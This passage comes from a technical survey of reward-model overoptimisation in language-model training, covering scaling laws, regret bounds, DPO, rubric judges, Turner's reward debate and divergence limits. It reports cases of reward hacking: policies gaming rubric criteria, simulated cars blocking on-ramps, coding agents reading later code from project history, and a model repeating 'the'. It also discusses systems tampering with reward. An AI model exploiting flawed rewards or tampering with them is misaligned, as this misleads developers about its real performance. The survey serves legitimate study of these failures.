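| 4B | Exact | Simulated optimum | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly favour logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M. Log M fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, and statistical tests found no significant difference between the two curves for any of the 0.6B settings. The tests did favour √(log M) for both larger proxies with exact labels.

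The two curves are hard to tell apart because both are nearly straight over this range. They also predict similar gains from more comparisons. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million would add about 0.85 times as much reward as going from 600 to 300,000 did if the square root of log M is right, and about 1.1 times as much if log M is right. Either way, collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a slow way to make stronger optimisation worthwhile.

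These fits concern the height of the peak in gold reward, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they test the advice about K only indirectly. Best-of-8,192 sampling also reaches a KL divergence of only about 8 nats, so it would miss any peak beyond that.

The theory assumes normally distributed rewards, but the gold scores for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined were all skewed towards low values. The good fits suggest that moderate departures from normality don't matter much. That finding doesn't extend to rare, extreme errors, which the simulated optimum can't reveal. Instead of training a policy, Aouad and colleagues reweighted 8,192 existing responses for each prompt, so no response could become more than 8,192 times as likely and no new kind of response could appear. Real training can change a policy much more than this. The labels also came from a model instead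 of people, and all the comparisons were between responses from the reference policy. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences, policy training and comparisons collected during optimisation for later work.

### Regret bounds for best-of-n and soft best-of-n

Best-of-n approximates the KL-regularised optimum without any training, and several guarantees cover both. In an early example, Mroueh shows that if the proxy is within ε of the true reward on every response, replacing the proxy with the true reward changes the upper bound on best-of-n's gain by at most 2ε, for any n. He also offers an explanation for overoptimisation. He assumes, based on earlier experiments, that the proxy increasingly overestimates the true reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The upper bound on the true gain then falls below σ√(2K).

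Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study a softer version of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r(y)/τ). It becomes ordinary best-of-n as τ approaches zero and the reference policy as τ grows. With unlimited samples it becomes the KL-regularised optimum. For rewards between 0 and R, they prove:

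KL ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−R/τ)) )

With R = 1, τ = 0.25 and n = 1,000, the limit is about 3.9 nats. It never exceeds R/τ, here 4 nats, so drawing more samples can't push the policy arbitrarily far.

Their regret bound compares soft best-of-n with the best policy under the true reward:

regret ≤ √ε_τ · (√C_proxy + √C_true) + R · √(2·log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)) + τ · log C_true

C_true is one divided by the reference policy's probability of giving a response with the highest true reward, and C_proxy is the same for the highest proxy reward. The error ε_τ is a weighted average of the squared reward error that gives more weight to large errors as τ falls. The middle term accounts for drawing too few samples, and the last term accounts for not always choosing the sample with the highest proxy reward. For ordinary best-of-n, the last term disappears and ε_τ becomes the largest squared error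 on any response.

Suppose R is 1, C_true and C_proxy are both 100, and n is so large that the middle term vanishes. The reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.01 and its largest error is 0.05. The bound for best-of-n is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is vacuous. For soft best-of-n with τ = 0.05, the bound is 0.43, with 0.2 from the reward model's error and 0.23 from softness.

The soft version's apparent advantage comes from the proof, so the theorems don't show that softening helps. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality directly to best-of-n replaces the largest error with the root-mean-square error and lowers its bound to 0.2. The theorems do show that the harm from best-of-n stops growing once n is large enough to find the top-scoring response reliably. This offers little reassurance for a language model, because the reference policy may give its top-scoring response so rarely that C_proxy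 is astronomically large.

The better evidence for softening comes from a small experiment by Aminian and colleagues. They generated responses to safety-related prompts with a 1-billion-parameter model, selected among them with either a strong or a weak reward model, and used a language model to judge true quality. With the weak reward model, quality fell as the number of responses, n, grew, and softer selection reduced the fall.

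## The case for assuming the optimisers actually in use

The theorems so far depend on quantities that developers can't easily observe, such as the distance between the proxy and the true reward or the scale of rare reward errors. Developers who use one training algorithm and one sampling procedure can instead optimise the proxy with those methods, track a better measure of quality, and claim safety only up to the point where that measure stops rising. A reward model that would fail under a perfect optimiser may be fine for 500 steps of training.

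### The original experiment

Most of this work goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Collecting enough human ratings to trace a whole curve would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

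They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, or proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-scoring responses more likely in small steps. They rescaled the gold rewards so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the variance was 1.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold reward:

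Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α gives the early gain and β determines how soon overoptimisation cancels it.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper calls α/(2β) the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β·log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β·d. Some invented coefficients show the difference:

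| | Best-of-n (α = 1, β = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (α = 1, β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats | 20.1 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 25 nats | 148 nats |

Best-of-n would need about 1,400 samples to reach this peak and about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. This sampling requirement gives some protection that training lacks.

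The peak for reinforcement learning is also harder to predict from early data. If β were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from 20 nats to 7, and if β were 0.3, it would move to 106. The same proportional changes in the β for best-of-n would move its peak to only 4 or 11 nats. A developer who estimates β from the rising part of a training run could easily misjudge where to stop.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they tried several formulas and kept the one that extrapolated best. That formula can't be right near the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

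The curves are averages, and results for single questions are much less regular. For a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 described a tornado, and it had a much higher proxy score but a gold reward of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than for the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't detect errors that it shares with the proxy.

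### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so larger reward models helped almost entirely by lowering β. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because below that the proxies were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons helped a lot.

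Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients to the variants of Goodhart's law. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each unit of proxy reward corresponds to a fixed fraction of a unit of gold reward, which is a half when the variances are equal. This regressional effect, which they associate with α, makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy but can't make the gold reward fall. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, where the policy's answers no longer resemble the reward model's training data.

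#### The size of the policy

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model, and found that the larger policy did not exploit it faster. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The result held with a second reward model.

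This is some reason to think today's measurements will apply to a larger model. But the evidence comes from only two sizes of policy, both small and both producing single answers, and the paper's warning about models that can manipulate the proxy also applies here.

#### KL divergence as a measure of effort

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same effect, whether that effect was an improvement or a harm. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy produced by the last one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

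Part of this divergence may be unrelated to reward. A policy that starts using different punctuation moves away from the starting policy without becoming better or worse, while a small, well-aimed change can make a large difference. The paper therefore advises against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods. A KL budget that is safe for one method can be far too large for another. With the invented coefficients above, the best stopping point for reinforcement learning is 20.1 nats, but best-of-n would by then have lost nearly two thirds of its peak gain.

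The two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

#### The KL penalty

None of these training runs used a KL penalty. In a separate test with several penalty weights, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, so it had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward, which widened the gap between them.

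Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they tested only one combination of policy and reward model. If it holds more widely, developers could replace the penalty with a stopping rule without losing any gold reward.

#### Collecting new comparisons

Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons during optimisation. Suppose they do this in k rounds of equal length, the coefficients stay the same, and the distances d add up. The formula for reinforcement learning then becomes:

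R(d) = d · (α − β·log d + β·log k)

For a fixed total distance, four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4·β·d to the gold reward. But the assumptions also imply that every round can add as much as the first, so four rounds, each run to its peak, would quadruple the gain, which is implausible. In their survey, Wang and colleagues report that retraining slows overoptimisation but that the benefit shrinks with each round.

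### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. If a policy is the KL-regularised optimum for some reward, that reward must equal τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy until that model predicts people's choices.

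The same pattern appears even though there is then no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty weights. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate generally rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs of the largest model performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

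The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the first formula. So the experiment supports a rise and then a fall in win rate, but doesn't show which formula is right.

The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately and the largest did so much less, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding about policy size. A likely explanation is that in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so making the policy larger also improves the reward model. Larger reward models were more robust in the earlier experiments.

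Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses that appear in none of the comparisons. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference policy gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons between those two, with each winning once. A policy that gives each of them half the time minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that gives each of them 0.5% of the time and the third answer, which nobody has judged, 99% of the time. In a small simulated environment, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

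### Choosing n from measurements

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, gives a measurement-based procedure for best-of-n. The "hacking threshold" described earlier exists only if the true reward rises and then falls as n grows. The reward can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, a pattern the paper calls "reward grokking". If it falls throughout, it is best not to select at all.

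To find the threshold, a developer scores a sample of responses with both the proxy and a stand-in for the true reward. Write r(u) for the average true reward of responses at percentile u of the proxy reward. Best-of-n gives percentile u a density of n·u^(n−1). Differentiating the average true reward with respect to n and setting the result to zero gives the condition:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

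The factor 1 + n·log u is positive above the percentile exp(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 100, for example, a small increase in n moves probability from responses below the 99th percentile to responses above it. The increase is worth making if the true reward, on a suitably weighted average, is higher above that percentile than below it. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically, and does the same for soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson.

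As an invented example, suppose the true reward at quantile u of the proxy is r(u) = u − 0.5·u^200. The true reward then rises with the proxy up to about the 98th percentile and drops to 0.5 at u = 1.

| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 |

The solution is n = 21. A developer who used 1,000 samples would pay about 50 times as much for a worse result.

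The paper's theorem that the curve changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 99th percentiles of the proxy and for those above the 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. Best-of-n then averages 0.92 at n = 7, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000. For best-of-n, the curve is certain to change direction at most once if r(u) does. Otherwise, the search may stop at a lower peak, and measuring the curve up to one value of n gives little information about larger values.

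Khalaf and colleagues tested the method with small proxies of 44 million parameters, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. A reward model trained on human preferences stood in for true reward. Where true reward peaked and then fell, choosing n or the softness of selection well avoided the fall. In a separate artificial test, where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of responses, well-tuned soft best-of-n still earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. The method needs true-reward scores only for calibration, so a slow, expensive judge could supply them.

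### Newer judges and human ratings

Several experiments from 2026 repeat the pattern with newer models and different kinds of reward. Some replace the reward model with an AI judge, a language model that compares two answers and picks the better one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges for creative writing. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and learned from Reddit votes on stories. It labelled pairs of stories for training smaller judges, and the smaller judges then supplied the preferences for training policies on newly written stories.

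Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak rating.

A judge with higher test accuracy can produce a worse policy if training runs long enough. In one case, training raised the accuracy of a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with it reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. (These are Elo ratings, calculated from pairwise wins and losses as in chess.) A policy trained with the original judge was at 542 by the same step. The more accurate judge would have been the better choice if training had stopped at the peak.

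The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Raychev and colleagues checked the gold judge only on human-written stories, where it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

Another common kind of reward is a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain, which an AI judge uses to mark answers. In one medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The proxy score climbed to 72%. The pattern was the same in science, but the gold score fell much further, dropping 22 points from its peak.

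A stronger judge helps up to a point. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, evaluated trained policies with a panel of three frontier models. When the training judge was weak, large gains on the proxy didn't carry over to the panel's evaluations. For instance, the policies learned to satisfy half of a two-part criterion and get credit for both parts. Stronger judges greatly reduced this but didn't eliminate it, and they couldn't correct for what the rubric left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. Automatic checks have gaps too. The US standards agency NIST reports that some coding agents have found information about later versions of the code in a project's history.

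All of these curves rely on AI models standing in for people. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. For a small KL divergence K, they prove that the gain in human rating is approximately:

gain ≈ A·√K + B·K

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. But here the coefficients come from rated examples, before any optimisation. A is the product of √2, the standard deviation of the human ratings, and their correlation with the proxy. B depends on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are, so two proxies with the same correlation can have different curves.

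Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Using both coefficients gave smaller errors than using A alone, but they checked the forecast only up to a divergence of 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 can already reach 0.19. They make no prediction about strong optimisation, and a negative B means only that the gains are slowing. When they trained a model with DPO, the gain was about half what the formula gives for ideal reweighting, and they had to use a reward model to score that test.

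Human data therefore support only the start of the curve, since the evidence for its peak and fall comes from stand-ins for human data. Aouad and colleagues' experiments on preference data and KL budgets have the same limitation.

### Does a trained system maximise its reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner gives a conceptual argument for studying real training methods. He argues that training a system with rewards doesn't usually produce a system that wants reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, in which reward is a number that determines how an update changes the network, making some actions more likely in similar situations. This role in training doesn't establish that the network will come to represent or pursue that number.

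Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments are mostly about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens them. In Turner's view, if the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened any tendency to seek it. A robot that cares about tidying might even avoid the button, since pressing it could change what the robot cares about.

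Two standard objections don't persuade him. One is that theorems show that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the highest reward. But those theorems require far more exploration than any real system could do. A learner that met their conditions would cross the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough, whereas people can decline to try it.

The other objection is that training selects for high reward. Turner agrees, but replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training can't distinguish a system that wants reward from one that wants to reach red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care mainly about it.

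He advises against looking for objectives that are safe to maximise. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he compares a training objective to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. He accepts the pessimistic view of perfect optimisers. A system that cared only about an evaluator's score would search for plans the evaluator overrates, and he is 95% confident that such plans exist. He therefore recommends against building that kind of system. Developers who want diamonds, for example, should train a system to value diamonds rather than high estimates of how many diamonds a plan will produce.

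#### Search without a desire for reward

This argument doesn't justify dismissing reward errors, because a system can exploit them without wanting reward. Best-of-n has no wants, yet it picked the answer about the tornado. The policies trained with PPO in the same experiments also came to exploit their proxies, and it's hard to believe that language models of that size were deliberately seeking a high score. If an overrated answer comes up during training and receives a high reward, the next update will make it more common. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes the related point that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model when the helper's output is the main system's training signal.

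Some systems also search against a score while they are running. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* points to Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many sequences of moves and concentrates on the ones with the highest estimated value. Game-playing systems like AlphaGo combine it with networks that learn from the results of the search. The commenter expects AI in general to develop this way and thinks most of the danger comes from such systems. Turner agreed with several of these points. He had already accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would maximise its reward, but he doesn't consider it a guide to real systems.

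Paul Christiano's objection, in the comments on the original essay, applies even to systems without explicit search. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour the first policy. The two policies earn different rewards only when the reward doesn't match success at the task, so this argument is stronger for a reward model with many errors. Turner replies that a system may settle on goals such as tidying before it can think about reward, and then act to keep them.

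The two views lead to different predictions:

| Situation | Turner's view | His critics' view |
|---|---|---|
| An overrated kind of answer never came up in training | The trained policy has no special tendency to give it | A capable policy may work out that it would score well, and give it |
| The reward was almost always right in training, and the system later gets a chance to tamper with it | It usually declines, because it values the task | It may take the chance once it understands what produces reward |
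| Training rewarded cheating on some tasks | The system learns the habits that those rewards strengthened | It may learn to look for high scores in general |

Both sides expect a flawed score to fail under a strong search, but they disagree about whether training produces systems that run such a search on their own initiative. Turner's alternative has a version of the original problem. If developers mistake convincing pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward a system for the plan that produced them, the system may come to value pictures. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do harm without ever trying to fool an evaluator.

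A safety claim based on measurement needs a test that covers all the optimisation in the finished product. If a policy answers directly and developers have stopped training it, they can measure it as it is. If the product also uses the learned score to choose among many samples or to plan ahead, the test has to include that search at full strength, because a curve from training alone leaves out some of the optimisation.

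## Does staying close to the reference policy limit the harm?

The answer depends on how developers measure closeness. A cap on density ratios, like the one a quantiliser obeys, limits how often a policy can give any particular output. A KL budget limits only an average, so it can let a rare output become common. Several researchers now recommend the chi-squared divergence, which is stricter than KL but looser than a cap on density ratios.

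### A one-in-a-million output

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain harmful output once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores that output above all others. The chi-squared divergence of a new policy is its average density ratio, taken over its own outputs, minus 1:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − 1

A quantiliser with q = 0.001 makes every output it keeps 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. Its largest density ratio is therefore 1,000, its chi-squared divergence is 999, and its KL divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Each of these values can be used to limit how far other policies move from the reference policy. We write p for the harmful output's probability under the reference policy and a for its probability under the new policy.

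- If density ratios are at most 1,000, then a is at most 1,000p, or 0.1%.
- If the chi-squared divergence is at most 999, a is largest when all other outputs shrink in proportion. The divergence is then (a − p)²/(p(1 − p)), which is close to a²/p, so a is at most about √(999p), or 3.2%.
- If the KL divergence is at most 6.9 nats, a is again largest when the other outputs shrink in proportion. The divergence is then at least a·log(1/p) − log 2, so a is at most (6.9 + 0.7)/13.8, or 55%.

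Without a limit, a maximiser gives the harmful output every time. Best-of-1,000 gives it whenever it appears among the samples. If p is the chance that a single sample is the harmful output, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^1,000, or 0.1%.

The limits differ so much because KL divergence and chi-squared divergence treat a large density ratio differently. At a probability of 55%, the harmful output is 550,000 times as likely as before. KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 13.2. Multiplying this by 0.55 gives 7.3 nats, and the reduction in every other output's probability brings the total down to 6.9. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, and multiplying that by 0.55 gives 302,500, about 300 times the limit of 999.

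The gap widens for rarer outputs:

| Reference probability | Density ratio ≤ 1,000 | Chi-squared ≤ 999 | KL ≤ 6.9 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 3.2% | 55% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 36.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000001% | 0.003% | 27% |

Making a harmful output a million times rarer in the reference policy only halves the worst case under a KL budget. Developers who remove nearly all dangerous text from the training data gain much less protection from a KL budget than from a cap.

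These figures are maximums. A KL-regularised optimiser gets near 55% only if the harmful output scores far above everything else, since otherwise it uses part of its allowed divergence on good answers. Under a cap on density ratios, only the rank of the harmful output's score matters.

The choice of measure also affects how much optimisation a safety test can justify. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 responses from the reference policy and finds nothing harmful. With 95% confidence, at most about 3 in 10,000 responses are harmful. To keep harmful responses below 10% of the total after optimisation, the developer could allow density ratios of up to 333, a chi-squared divergence of up to 33, or a KL divergence of up to 0.49 nats. Selecting the best 61% of responses would reach that KL limit.

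### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso study what happens when the reward model's errors have no upper limit. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy can reach any average proxy reward within any limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, however small. Such a policy raises the probability of a reward above a large threshold t to c/t. Those rewards add at least about c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t)·log((c/t)/P(reward > t)), where P is the probability under the reference policy, and it shrinks to zero as t grows.

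For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, and the aim is to raise the average by at least 10:

| Threshold t | Chance under the reference policy | New chance | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

If the tail were exponential, with a chance of e^(−t), the same moves would cost about 10 nats at any of these thresholds.

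A policy that differs this little from the reference policy can't have much more true reward, provided the true reward is light-tailed. So the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward stays no higher than where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but their theorem shows only that optimisation fails to raise the true reward, not that the true reward falls below the reference level. A tiny KL divergence rules out a large fall if losses are also light-tailed. But if losses are heavy-tailed, applying the same construction to them shows that a policy with a tiny KL divergence could lose any amount of true reward.

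#### When errors are harmless

Errors are much less of a problem if they are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. The KL-regularised optimum reweights each response by the exponential of its proxy reward divided by the penalty coefficient τ. Because the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and the error, this weight is the product of one factor for each. If the two are independent, the optimiser raises the true reward as much as it would without the error, though raising the error as well adds to the KL divergence. Weakening the penalty then increases the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper bound.

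Independence is a strong condition, and light tails alone can't replace it. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right when the true reward is outside the range from −1 to 1, and it has normally distributed errors with variance 4 inside that range. These errors average zero at every level of true reward. But very high proxy scores come almost entirely from errors on mediocre responses, so selecting for ever higher scores never gets the average true reward much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection still favours the best of the mediocre responses, so the limit is 1.)

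#### Caps don't guarantee a benefit either

Methods that limit density ratios also fail when the proxy reward's error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that, like a quantiliser, picks at random among responses whose proxy reward exceeds some threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward returns to the reference policy's level as the threshold rises. The quantiliser's limit on expected harm still holds, but optimisation no longer brings any benefit.

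In simulations of best-of-n with n up to 65,536, the true reward rose throughout when the error was normally distributed. In five of six settings with lognormal or Student's t errors, the true reward peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined. When the error followed the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, best-of-n never did noticeably better than a single sample.

### Tails in real reward models

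Nobody can observe a reward model's error directly, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the model's scores. The scores could be light-tailed even if the true reward and the error were both heavy-tailed, but only if the two cancelled out, which Kwa and colleagues consider unlikely.

Two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion, each scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 responses written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the chat responses. One outlier made Starling's scores for random tokens ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor proxy for what a language model would write.

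Sampling reveals little about responses rarer than one in 30,000, so the paper also used an algorithm originally developed for jailbreaks to search for high-scoring text. The best text it found scored only about two points above typical responses, and the chat model's log probability of producing it was about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

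These results are reassuring about the worst kind of failure in those two models, and the low-skewed gold scores from Aouad and colleagues' four prompts are also consistent with a light upper tail. But a stronger search might find higher scores, and the test of the two models didn't cover larger reward models or rewards from other sources, such as profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed.

Light tails also don't protect against the harmful output in the opening example. Any reward over a finite set of texts is bounded and therefore light-tailed. A developer with a budget of several nats needs to know whether a rare output scores far above the rest, and asymptotic theorems don't settle that.

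If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorem for independent errors predicts no overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues found plenty of it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the true reward. Whatever makes a reward model overrate a response may also make the response bad. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or better searches might find heavy tails in the open ones too.

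#### An artificial heavy tail

To test whether training would produce the failure in practice, Kwa and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters using PPO. They added a heavy-tailed bonus to the reward, based on how often the word "the" appeared, and adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" slightly too often. Later, its responses repeated "the" over and over, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

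This outcome looks worse than a return to the reference level, since the reference policy at least produced sentences. The theorem shows that policies with a high proxy reward and a tiny KL divergence exist, but training does not necessarily reach them. According to the paper, with an ordinary penalty both the proxy reward and the KL divergence will probably grow large, which may still increase the true reward. The paper describes failure as more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target.

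Clipping the reward would have prevented the failure in this experiment, but it distorts the objective for some tasks. A trading agent with a clipped reward, for example, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Limiting chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* replaces the assumption about tails with one about correlation. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Then:

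true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

To prove this, we standardise both rewards and split the proxy into r times the true reward plus a remainder, which has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² from the reference can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference. So the remainder can account for at most √((1 − r²)·χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

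If the correlation r is 0.9, the χ² divergence is 9 and the proxy gain is 2, the true gain is at least 0.77. If r is 0.5 instead, the bound is −1.2, so the policy could be worse than the reference policy. The proxy can be very wrong about rare behaviour as long as the correlation is high, because the standard deviation already includes those errors. The √(2K) bound for KL divergence instead depends on a scale for extreme errors, which can be much larger than the standard deviation.

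#### States as well as actions

For agents, Laidlaw and colleagues also switch from comparing action probabilities in each state, as the KL penalty in RLHF does, to comparing occupancy measures, which record how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there. Small changes in action probabilities can add up over time. In their diabetes simulator, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy had similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

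They tested the idea in five settings. In the traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on commuting time. Without a penalty, self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could go faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

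| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In the diabetes simulator, most of the improvement came from comparing occupancies, and changing from KL to chi-squared added little. Chi-squared mattered more in the tomato task, a small grid world. In RLHF, where each response is a single decision and the two kinds of comparison are the same, chi-squared scored 0.13 higher than KL, which is less than the variation between KL runs. Choosing the best penalty weight also required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have, but the chi-squared penalty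 worked well over a wider range of weights, so that choice matters less.

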